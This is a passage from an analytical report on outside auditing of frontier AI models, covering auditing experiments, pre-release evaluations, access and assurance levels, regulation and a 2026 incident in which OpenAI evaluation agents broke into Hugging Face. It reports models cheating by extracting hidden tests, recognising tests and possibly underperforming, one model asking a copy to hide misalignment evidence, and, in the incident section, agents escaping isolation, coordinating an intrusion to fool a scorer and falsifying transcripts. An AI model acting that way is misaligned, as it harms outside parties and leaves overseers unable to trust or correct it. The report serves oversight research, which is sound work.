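- Having the model continue raw text, with no chat format, raised success to 58.0%.
- Having it write the user's next message raised success to 53.2%.
- Supplying the first words of its reply raised success to 51.6%.

These tools helped only when a second AI model wrote many varied prompts for them. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, it did no better than with chat alone.

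White-box tools helped with some models. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents about the planted behaviour, with the weaker of two methods for preventing confessions. On models with the stronger method, the tools did slightly worse than chat alone. One tool, which altered activations to make the model more honest, reduced overall success to 22.3% because models often confessed to faults they did not have, which misled the agent.

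The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that newer ones have long overtaken, and a more capable agent might make better use of white-box tools. Auditors would also still need the provider's cooperation, because an ordinary chat window does not let them remove the chat format or write the first words of a reply.

### Planted and natural faults

A planted fault may be much easier to find inside a model than one that arises on its own. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to give small models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food or a habit of mentioning submarines in military conversations. Although they adjusted the training so that the versions showed the same quirk about equally often, white-box tools detected it far more easily in some versions than in others.

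The quirks were often harder to detect when the researchers mixed them into a model's original training data, which is closer to how real faults arise. *How to train your model organism* (2026) also found that measures of a planted fault's realism correlated with how well auditing tools worked on medical models. It did not show that realism caused the difference, but both studies give reason to distrust high scores on a single set of planted faults.

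Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied faults that nobody had planted. They ran language models on real users' prompts, found unexpected behaviour, and edited the prompts to discover its cause. In one case, Gemma misread a short function that generates random numbers because of the names of its parameters. It gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses when they were called "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were called "a" and "b".

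The researchers then asked an AI agent to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Sometimes the agent saw only the transcript, and sometimes it could also use one of three tools for reading activations. All three had helped in earlier games with planted faults, but none improved the agent's predictions here. A planted secret often shows up in the activations as a concept unrelated to the conversation. But the cause of Gemma's mistake was already in the prompt, and the tools' output almost never included the link between the parameter names and the error.

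For this kind of fault, queries work better than internals because an auditor can edit the prompt and see whether the behaviour changes. A full investigation cost about $1–2. However, the test favours queries, since Karvonen and colleagues kept only behaviours whose causes they could establish by editing prompts. Internals may still be the best evidence when no such experiment is possible, for instance when an auditor wants to know whether a model behaved well because it internally represented the situation as a likely test, without mentioning this in its output.

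For questions like this, Anthropic has used one of the three tools, the natural language autoencoder, which turns a model's activations into written descriptions. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that the tool revealed cases during the training of Claude Opus 4.8 in which the model appeared to be reasoning about a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's answer mentioned. Such descriptions are hard to verify, and the tool is known to produce false ones.

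Bazzani and Mossing therefore tested the tool on questions with known answers. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small model, to identify the native language of people who had written essays in English. It did better with the tool's descriptions of its activations than with the essays themselves, which suggests that the tool had revealed information that the model contained but could not put into its answers. But Claude Opus 4.8, given only the essays, did much better than Qwen3-8B did with either, so using a more capable model removed most of the need for internal access. Training the tool for longer made its descriptions capture the activations more accurately but worsened its performance on some auditing tests.

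### When queries can replace access

Queries can replace access to the model when the audited property is a property of the outputs and the auditor knows the deployment population and can tell true answers from false ones. An honest lender's gap in approval rates between groups meets all three conditions if the auditor has a representative sample of real applicants, with each one's income and group. A factual error that an auditor can reproduce by editing a prompt also meets them. In such cases, a company that refuses access to its model could reasonably offer more queries instead.

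More queries help much less when the provider or the model has disguised the answers, because they mostly produce more disguised answers. The auditor then needs either independent evidence of what the answers should be or permission to do more than query. That permission doesn't have to include full access. In the lie-detection task, access to a single hidden layer provided most of the benefit, while in the sandbagging game the auditor needed permission to train the model.

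These experiments do not test some of the strongest reasons for white-box access. Goyal and colleagues did not ask an auditor to find a rare failure, such as one triggered by a secret phrase, and their probes had no gradients to guide a search for one. They also provided hidden layers only for the queries the auditor had made. An auditor with a copy of the weights could run as many queries as its computing resources allowed, without the provider seeing them. Access to the weights would therefore also supply the data, so the auditor would not have to negotiate for the two separately.

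None of the experiments tested for interaction harm. The classifiers had no applicants who might stop applying, and the language models had no users who returned every day for months. Goyal and colleagues suggest extending their method to internal documents and deployment logs. Such an experiment could compare how much an auditor learns from seeing another hidden layer with how much it learns from a month of records from real use.

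## Outside tests of frontier models before release

The company that built an unreleased frontier model decides how much of it an outside auditor sees. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that, until recently, outside evaluators often received only the final checkpoint, the finished version of the model, shortly before release. They usually queried it through an API for a few days or weeks. Some worked under a private contract that let the company review their report before publication.

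Companies do most of the testing themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) mapped 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents that companies publish about new models, and classed 68% as internal. The same few outside evaluators appeared repeatedly, and some had funding from developers whose models they helped evaluate. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, system cards sometimes do not name the outsiders involved.

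### Two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR is a non-profit that measures what AI models can do without human help. It takes no payment for its evaluations, but companies give it access to models and free usage. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since March 2023. OpenAI or Anthropic took part in 12 of them, and the other three covered Chinese models that anyone could download.

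In November 2025, METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, and published an unusually exact timeline:

- **November 4:** METR received an early checkpoint.
- **November 5:** It received a version with visible reasoning, and sent OpenAI a list of questions about the model.
- **November 7:** It received a different checkpoint.
- **November 10:** OpenAI answered the most critical questions.
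- **November 11:** METR learned that the November 7 checkpoint was the final one.
- **November 12:** METR learned that a bug might have affected its results for that checkpoint, and that it should ideally run the tests again.
- **November 14:** METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report.

METR collected its main results in the two days between the November 12 warning and sharing its preliminary report. Without OpenAI's cooperation, it would not have known that it needed to repeat anything. OpenAI also did not guarantee that it would delete queries to the version with visible reasoning, so it could have kept METR's test tasks. A company that keeps an evaluator's tasks could train its next model on them, though METR does not suggest that OpenAI misused its tasks.

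METR estimated the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes (95% confidence interval 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes), meaning that it succeeds half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person that long. To judge risk from this figure, METR also relied on written assurances from OpenAI. The company said, for example, that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities, had not directly trained the model to disguise its reasoning, and knew of no evidence that contradicted METR's core results. METR said it had not verified these statements and assumed they were true.

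METR's contract with OpenAI included a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report's text. METR understood informally that they would check only for confidential material, and says it did not change its conclusions or tone because of their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". METR's openness about these terms makes its report easier to trust, but if a company blocks an unfavourable conclusion under a contract like this, the public may never learn that the conclusion existed.

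### When the released system differs from the tested one

In April 2025, Meta released its Llama 4 models and announced a score that put one of them, Maverick, in second place on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people compare answers from two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better one. The score belonged to an "experimental chat version" that Meta had tuned for conversation and did not release. When LMArena added the downloadable version, it ranked 32nd. Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, but LMArena tightened its rules and said Meta should have made the difference clearer.

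LMArena could measure the difference because Meta had published the weights of the released version. With a closed model, an evaluator can query the public service after release but cannot see which version is answering.

A company can also change how a system behaves without changing the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls this configuration drift. Hidden instructions, filters, memory, available tools and limits on use affect what a user gets, and companies frequently update them without asking outsiders to test again. Changing which model handles which requests has a similar effect, and these routing rules can vary by user or time of day.

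Suppose a company's main model completes 60% of a set of dangerous tasks. When its servers are busy, the company sends some requests to a cheaper model that completes 20%. If a quarter of an evaluator's requests go to the cheaper model, the measured rate is

$$0.75 \times 60\% + 0.25 \times 20\% = 50\%$$

The evaluator would underestimate the main model and would not know why. Reserving the main model for the evaluator would correct the estimate, but ordinary users would still get the cheaper model at busy times. If that model is worse at refusing harmful requests, the evaluator could miss the problem.

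Limits on the number of queries make rare failures hard to rule out. To be 95% confident that a model gives a harmful answer less than once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator needs about 30,000 attempts with no harmful answers. At 1,000 attempts a day, that takes 30 days, and a week of testing could rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 2,300. Grey-box access can help, because if the company shares the probability the model assigns to each word, the evaluator can calculate how likely a particular harmful answer is without waiting for the model to produce it.

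Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, recommend letting evaluators switch off a model's filters and test "helpful-only" versions, which have had no training to refuse harmful requests. This would separate the model's abilities from the effect of its filters. But evaluators who test only the unprotected version may overestimate the danger to the public, so they also need to test the protected version to find out what users can get out of it. Even then, a model that refuses a harmful request in a single chat may carry it out when other software splits the work into many small steps.

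### When the model cheats

METR (2026) had somewhat better access when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR received the final checkpoint, the model's raw reasoning and a "railfree" version, whose name suggests the usual safeguards were off. The contract gave OpenAI the same right of approval as before.

This time the model cheated so often that METR could not obtain a reliable measurement. In one task, it packed code into its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts:

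| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Outside the range METR can measure reliably |

With GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, counting cheating as success raised the estimate only from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes. Seven months later, with GPT-5.6 Sol, the same choice changed the estimate more than twentyfold, and METR did not consider any of the figures robust. Based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, METR still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. Part of METR's evidence therefore came from the company whose model it was evaluating.

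GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed things fairly openly. OpenAI's monitoring caught incidents inside the company, including an attempt by the model to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misalignment, and OpenAI told METR about them. METR found this somewhat reassuring and took it as a sign that OpenAI would also detect something worse, such as a model systematically seeking power. This is some evidence that the monitoring works, but it does not show that OpenAI would catch a model that hid its misbehaviour more carefully.

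METR says that if a later model misbehaved much less, it might be better behaved or just better at avoiding detection. According to METR, a traditional test before release cannot show which is true, because that would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

### Models that recognise a test

In Japan, Meta's staff had to work out which searches regulators would run, but a frontier model can sometimes recognise a test without the company's help. METR expected its tasks to be relatively easy for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to identify as tests, and could not rule out that the model had deliberately underperformed. METR found no sign of this in 81 transcripts with visible reasoning, but noted that it might not have found direct evidence even if the model had deliberately underperformed.

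A model's suspicion that it is being tested is often easiest to see in the reasoning it writes before it answers. In his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn (2025), who heads Apollo Research, put the rate of such suspicions at 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for some experimental models. He also described models searching for files with names like "grader.py" during tests. The experimental models may not be typical of released ones, so these two rates alone do not establish a trend.

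A model's recognition that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does. Apollo Research and OpenAI tested this by editing the reasoning of o3, an older OpenAI model, and counting covert actions, in which the model hides or distorts relevant information. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that removing the model's thoughts about being tested raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such thoughts lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. If the model behaves in ordinary use as it did with those thoughts removed, the unedited test understated the rate by almost half. But these edits may also disturb the model in other ways, and the effect could be much larger or smaller in newer models.

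Models can also recognise a test without mentioning it. When Anthropic examined the activations of Claude Mythos Preview, it found signs of unspoken suspicion in 6.5% of cases, while the model put its suspicion into words in only 0.8%. An evaluator who could read only the reasoning would have missed most of these cases. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* warns that competition may push companies towards models whose reasoning people cannot read at all, which would remove even that evidence.

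A model's answers can also depend on who appears to be asking. In August 2026, the non-profit Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks while varying the apparent identity of the user. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) reports that the effects were small on average, but models answered more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI lab. Older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they had recognised the person. Newer ones no longer did, according to Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce.

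Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model when it does not detect that they are looking. Steinhardt objected that sampling random interactions does not help anyone anticipate new problems. Such sampling is also hard before release, when the model has no ordinary users. The company could replay users' conversations with an earlier model, but outsiders do not have those conversations.

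Companies' own safety tests can also be less reliable if the model recognises that it is being tested. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". But it thought the model's ability to recognise tests might have weakened Anthropic's assessment, and pointed to some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed.

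Tests of honesty and obedience are more vulnerable than capability tests when a model suspects it is being tested, because it can pass them just by behaving well while it thinks someone is watching. In a capability test, such a model may still show the evaluator what it can do, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it worked hard to get high scores. The evidence therefore does not support Apollo Research's broader argument that evaluators should now assume that every model recognises tests and that this materially affects any result from input-output access.

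Apollo Research's specific requests are easier to defend. It wants evaluators to have access to raw reasoning, activations, fine-tuning and versions with fewer safeguards. If a company's own testers can suppress a model's internal signs of recognising a test, outside evaluators should also be able to. Anthropic suppressed these signs in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview and found some increase in certain kinds of misbehaviour. Apollo Research is an outside evaluator and would benefit from such access, but this result came from Anthropic's own tests.

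### Three levels of access

Evaluators and companies have had no common way to describe the access evaluators had when they produced a result. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, each of which includes everything in the one before it.

| Access level | What the company provides | What the evaluator can establish |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries to several versions, raw reasoning, a way to switch off filters, and basic facts about training and safeguards | Obvious vulnerabilities; no more than basic assurance |
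| AL2 | Fine-tuning, word probabilities, control over how the model picks words, filters' responses, and a description of the company's test methods | More reliable estimates of dangerous abilities, and how well safeguards withstand determined attacks |
| AL3 | Activations, gradients, full internal test reports, and a detailed breakdown of training data | The most accurate estimate of the model's maximum abilities, and whether the company's reported results hold up |

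Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for models with significantly greater abilities, and AL3 for the largest advances or when a release decision depends on the evaluation. They consider AL2 clearly feasible for companies. The risks include evaluators using word probabilities to work out details of a model's design, or carrying knowledge from one company to another.

All three levels allow the evaluator at least 20 business days, which is longer than many real evaluations last. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The proposal describes AL1 as too short for designing new tests and AL2 as allowing longer, which is inconsistent with setting the same minimum for both.

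Companies often keep changing a model until shortly before release, so an evaluator given a longer window of 20 business days may test a version that nobody will use. METR published its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on November 19, six business days after learning which checkpoint was final. To give METR 20 business days with that checkpoint, OpenAI would have had to hold the finished model back for almost three more weeks.

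### Four levels of assurance

Readers need to know more than what access the auditors had to judge how far to trust a conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore proposes four AI Assurance Levels that also reflect how long the auditors work, how much of the company they examine and how much they have to accept without checking.

| Assurance level | Type of audit | Example of a conclusion | What it can still miss |
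|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks, mostly through an API | In three weeks of tests, the auditor found no sign that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that are hard to bring out; any intentional concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with grey-box access, internal documents and interviews | The auditor reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
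| AAL-3, high | Several years, with white-box access and continuous monitoring | The company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that involves tampering with the monitoring; compromised hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with hardware checks and unannounced inspections | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Completely new methods of evasion |

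The levels differ most in how much auditors trust the company. At AAL-1, auditors largely accept its statements as true. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on direct evidence and check that the model they tested is the one in use, for example by comparing statistical patterns in its answers. This check could have caught a substitution like the one with Llama 4. But auditors at AAL-2 still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. Detecting most concealment requires AAL-3, and AAL-4 is meant for situations such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

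A company may have dozens of versions of its models, including internal ones with more permissions and fewer safeguards than the public product. An AAL-1 audit of the best-known product could be correct and still miss a more dangerous system. Tests of a final checkpoint also come too late for risks that arise while staff are already using the model internally. This is one reason Anthropic and OpenAI began placing evaluators inside their companies in autumn 2026.

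*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. It counts METR's earlier review of an Anthropic sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits, so in January 2026 the best existing practice had reached only the lowest level. It very roughly estimates the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels. These sums are small for a frontier AI company. Finding enough qualified auditors may be harder than paying for the audits, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 also depend on monitoring technology that was not ready when the proposal appeared.

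### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to evaluate general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Its Code of Practice sets out how they can comply. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements. Signatories must normally use independent outside evaluators as well as their own. The Code makes exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe, and for companies that searched for qualified evaluators but found none.

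According to Charnock and colleagues, the Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. It also requires "appropriate" access, which may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, but it does not specify which kinds of access belong in each category. Charnock and colleagues match these categories to their three levels of access and place white-box access beyond the state of the art, because no outside evaluator had publicly tried it on a closed frontier model. Apollo Research argues that white-box access should count as the state of the art for testing whether people could lose control of a model.

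This disagreement could affect what companies have to provide. If regulators define the state of the art by what companies have already shared, a company can keep the standard low by sharing little. Regulators could avoid this by defining it by what the test needs, but evaluators would have to show that deeper access produces better results. Laboratory experiments support that claim for only some tasks.

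New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Paypers, a trade publication, reports in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The penalty for a first violation can reach $1 million. These duties would give outsiders more information, but they do not give evaluators the right to test a model before its release.

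Illinois goes further with a law signed in July 2026, the first in any US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits start in 2028, and their value will depend on how much the auditors can see and how thoroughly they investigate. In Europe, the yearly audits of social media platforms have varied widely in depth, even when the same accounting firm carried them out.

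The American rules also largely omit harm that builds up through use. *Frontier AI Auditing* compares four kinds of risk, one of which includes emotional dependence on AI, AI-induced psychosis and encouragement of self-harm. It finds that the EU Code partly covers this category, while the RAISE Act and a similar California law do not. A company could therefore comply with the RAISE Act without examining the kind of harm that ChatGPT's heaviest users experienced.

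### What companies do with the findings

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes outside evaluations as additional evidence for claims about a model's abilities and safeguards. For the public to benefit, companies also have to act when the evidence is bad. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) looked for public signs that companies do act on such evidence. Stephen Casper, one of its authors, also led the earlier paper arguing that input-output access is not enough for a rigorous audit.

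The researchers collected 1,120 findings from 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. They classed 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard under the companies' own frameworks. Of these, 179 met their criteria for significant risk. They then looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. They counted a response only if the company had publicly documented it and linked it to the finding.

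They found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%. Governments and other policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case led to binding action.

Companies may have addressed many of the 154 findings behind the 86% figure, but outsiders cannot work out how many from the public record. A company may fix a problem without announcing it, sometimes for good reason, since describing a fix in detail can help people get around it. It may announce a new safeguard without crediting the evaluator who prompted it. Whether a response was proportionate is also partly a matter of judgement. Companies could make this possible to check by replying to each significant finding and letting the evaluator test the fix.

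## The Hugging Face break-in: investigating an incident inside OpenAI

The company Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for people to download. In July 2026, AI agents broke into its servers. According to *What happened*, a Substack post about the attack, the public learned on July 16 that an autonomous AI system was responsible, and on July 21 that the models were OpenAI's.

OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation in which each agent (a model working through a task on its own, with software tools) had to break into a practice target through one particular flaw. It had not asked the agents to attack Hugging Face or anyone else. Starting July 7, it launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange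 messages, and about 700 took part in the break-in.

Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI later said that credentials on four other platforms had also been compromised. The company took at least a week to realise that its own models were behind the attack. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, it found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

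### Six days at OpenAI's offices

OpenAI invited METR to investigate. The only outside investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, working with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between the end of July and August 16, and used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models.

The two sides agreed on seven questions beforehand. Six were about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. The seventh, which OpenAI requested, was whether the evaluation itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. OpenAI also set the period under investigation, June 26 to July 13.

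About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public. METR could not query the research model. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. METR could describe the general scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information from the report.

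Under these terms, METR had the records and could question staff, but could not send the main model any inputs. Outside auditors usually have the opposite access. The researchers who tested Facebook's advertisements, for example, could send the system as many inputs as they could pay for, but never saw its records.

### How the evidence grew between visits

On the first visit, OpenAI provided about 80 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, then about 200 more. It had selected them by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR checked how complete the set was by picking messages at random from the agents' main message board and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. Of 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack, it could trace only three to a transcript.

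METR wrote in its second draft that it might be missing important events. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then invited METR back to study about 1,200 transcripts, some of which METR had already seen. This time METR traced 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in its collection, and 93 of them to the exact action.

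METR concludes that these agents wrote well over 95% of the messages. The sample supports a slightly weaker claim, because one of its 100 messages was untraced, which puts the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the untraced share at about 5.4%. Some transcripts also had gaps, so METR estimates that it covered a bit over 90% of the activity.

The extra data changed the findings. METR learned only on the third visit that some agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts. If the inquiry had ended after the planned two days, the report would have missed this and relied on a minority of the evidence, chosen by the company under investigation.

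### What the agents were trying to do

The agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. They shared discoveries, assigned work and set rules for managing shared tools. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that could help the others.

METR thinks the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test. Early accounts said they wanted to steal the solutions. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they had found other ways to produce the required answers. But they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject those answers, so they looked for ways to fool it. They hoped that records held by Hugging Face would show how it worked. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, and the agents could have received full marks without attacking anyone.

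The evidence on motive is weaker than the evidence on numbers. METR had AI software label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The software found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them and in solutions or other agents' transcripts in 89. When it had to choose a main motive, it picked the scorer for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. METR says the two motives are often hard to tell apart and that it did not have time to check the labels in detail.

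Many agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." More than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the message board joined in. METR found one that refused to take part and a few that limited what they did. In all the transcripts, it found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them alerted anyone.

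At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained falsified records of actions. The falsifications METR found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' reasoning behind them was about fooling the scorer. METR found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to hide from people.

### How far METR trusted its findings

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The investigators could not read them all, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. METR found that these agents made frequent errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, one of the agents under study had given a malicious change to Hugging Face's software an innocent-looking description,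 and the analysis did not make clear that the description was deceptive.

METR did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying about the evidence, but was not confident that it would have caught any lies. It was therefore less sure of its conclusions than it would be about a simpler incident that people could investigate by hand. It also could not rule out that some agents had falsified their transcripts too well for anyone to notice.

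Some findings depend on this analysis more than others. OpenAI counted the 1,200 agents on the message board with a simple text search, similar to one METR had proposed. The count of 700 attackers comes from GPT-5.6 Sol's reading of the transcripts, as do the findings about motive and deception, which require much more judgement. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people is probably the least secure of the main findings, because the model could have missed such attempts or excused them.

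METR says the redactions had less effect on the main conclusions. Its private report contained more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed it to publish 30 word for word, so METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some background on how it had trained and used the research model. METR says the published report marks every redaction that was important to its conclusions.

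METR also admits that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its drafting and editing decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. Even unlimited data would not have removed that pressure, because METR depended on the company's goodwill for its next invitation.

Under the agreed scope, METR did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. It also did not examine the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, which continued after July 13.

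### Why this was an interaction harm

One attacker's transcript from July 11 shows it trying to break into Hugging Face. But an auditor who gave the same model the same task in a properly isolated environment might never have seen such an attempt, because the attack grew out of exchanges between agents, and OpenAI's own decisions made those exchanges possible.

The agents shared an internal system for downloading software that did not keep their activity separate, so an agent that had failed at its task could find others with the same problem. There were many such agents, since the evaluation's designers estimate that 30–40% of the targets cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. Some agents had large enough budgets to work for days. OpenAI had also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cybersecurity requests, as is common when testing what a model can do. METR did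 not study the filters but thinks they would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

OpenAI also had warnings. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an OpenAI team saw models reaching the open internet in late May, and that an alert in June did not stop the evaluation. OpenAI's technical report describes agents sending each other unexpected messages in May and causing an outage in early July. The company replaced the affected system on July 6, which erased the agents' messages, and approved new experiments the next day. By July 8, agents were communicating again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the technical report shows that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

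It is less clear how much the attack depended on the number of agents. One agent found the credentials that first gave the group access to Hugging Face accounts, and later discovered the first way into the company's servers. METR cautions that some of the coordination may have distracted the agents more than it helped them. But the agent that found the credentials was apparently following up a request on the message board, and hundreds of others joined after it shared its results. Without the board, one agent might still have broken in, but the attack would probably have been much smaller.

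### Could a test before release have caught it?

Apollo Research argued in September 2026 that testing final checkpoints could not have caught the incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, had made a similar point in July in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026): "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm."

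This is right for the research model. OpenAI did not plan to release it, so there was no final checkpoint for outsiders to test before release. Apollo Research also points out that many risks depend on how a company monitors its models and responds to bad behaviour. No test of a model could have shown that OpenAI would restart its experiments a day after replacing the system that the agents had compromised.

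The case of GPT-5.6 Sol is less clear-cut. METR published its evaluation of the model on June 26, the day OpenAI says an agent first took administrative control of the shared download system. METR had been somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught the model misbehaving inside the company. The break-in weakens that reassurance, because OpenAI noticed some of the warning signs and still did not prevent the attack.

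An evaluator might have learned more from a more realistic test, such as giving many copies of GPT-5.6 Sol impossible tasks, letting them find a way to communicate, and watching whether they cooperated to cheat. The model's later behaviour suggests that some copies would have. Outside tests have also exposed related behaviour by accident. OpenAI says that in two incidents, external testers found that its models had gone beyond the intended limits of a cybersecurity test. METR notes that other companies' agents have improvised message boards too.

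Such a test would have to be large. Suppose each agent has a 0.05% chance of finding a way out of its environment. In a test with 20 agents, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 1%. With 10,000 agents, it is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0005)^{10{,}000} \approx 99.3\%$$

If the agents can communicate, one that finds a way out can show it to all the others. An evaluator could reduce the number of agents needed by planting an easy way to communicate, but would then learn how the model behaves once it finds one, not how likely it is to find one in the company's real systems. To study those systems, the evaluator would need a faithful copy, which only the company could provide.

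Apollo Research's claim is therefore too strong as a statement about what tests can detect. A multi-agent test of the final checkpoint could have shown in advance that GPT-5.6 Sol was willing to join in. But it would have been a poor way to prevent this attack, which came mostly from another model and depended on failures in OpenAI's procedures.

### What METR had asked for

On July 28, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI, METR published a proposal for how independent researchers should investigate serious incidents. METR wanted the researchers to find out what drove the misbehaviour and how training and working conditions had produced it. According to The Decoder, METR thought a full investigation could take weeks or months, but a narrower one could provide basic facts sooner.

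| What METR's proposal called for | What OpenAI provided |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR used mainly for analysis; no access to the research model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts and the main message board, mostly after METR asked for more; no direct access to OpenAI's data systems |
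| Interviews with staff | Detailed conversations with nine researchers |
| Automated searches of training data for similar incidents | Nothing; training was outside the agreed scope |
| For the most thorough investigations, experiments that remove parts of the training data | Nothing |

OpenAI thus gave METR most of what it needed to reconstruct the attack, but almost nothing that would explain how the models had come to behave this way. OpenAI gave a partial explanation in its own technical report, published on the same day as METR's. According to The Next Web, that report found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside the agreed scope, so the most important explanation of the agents' behaviour rests on OpenAI's word.

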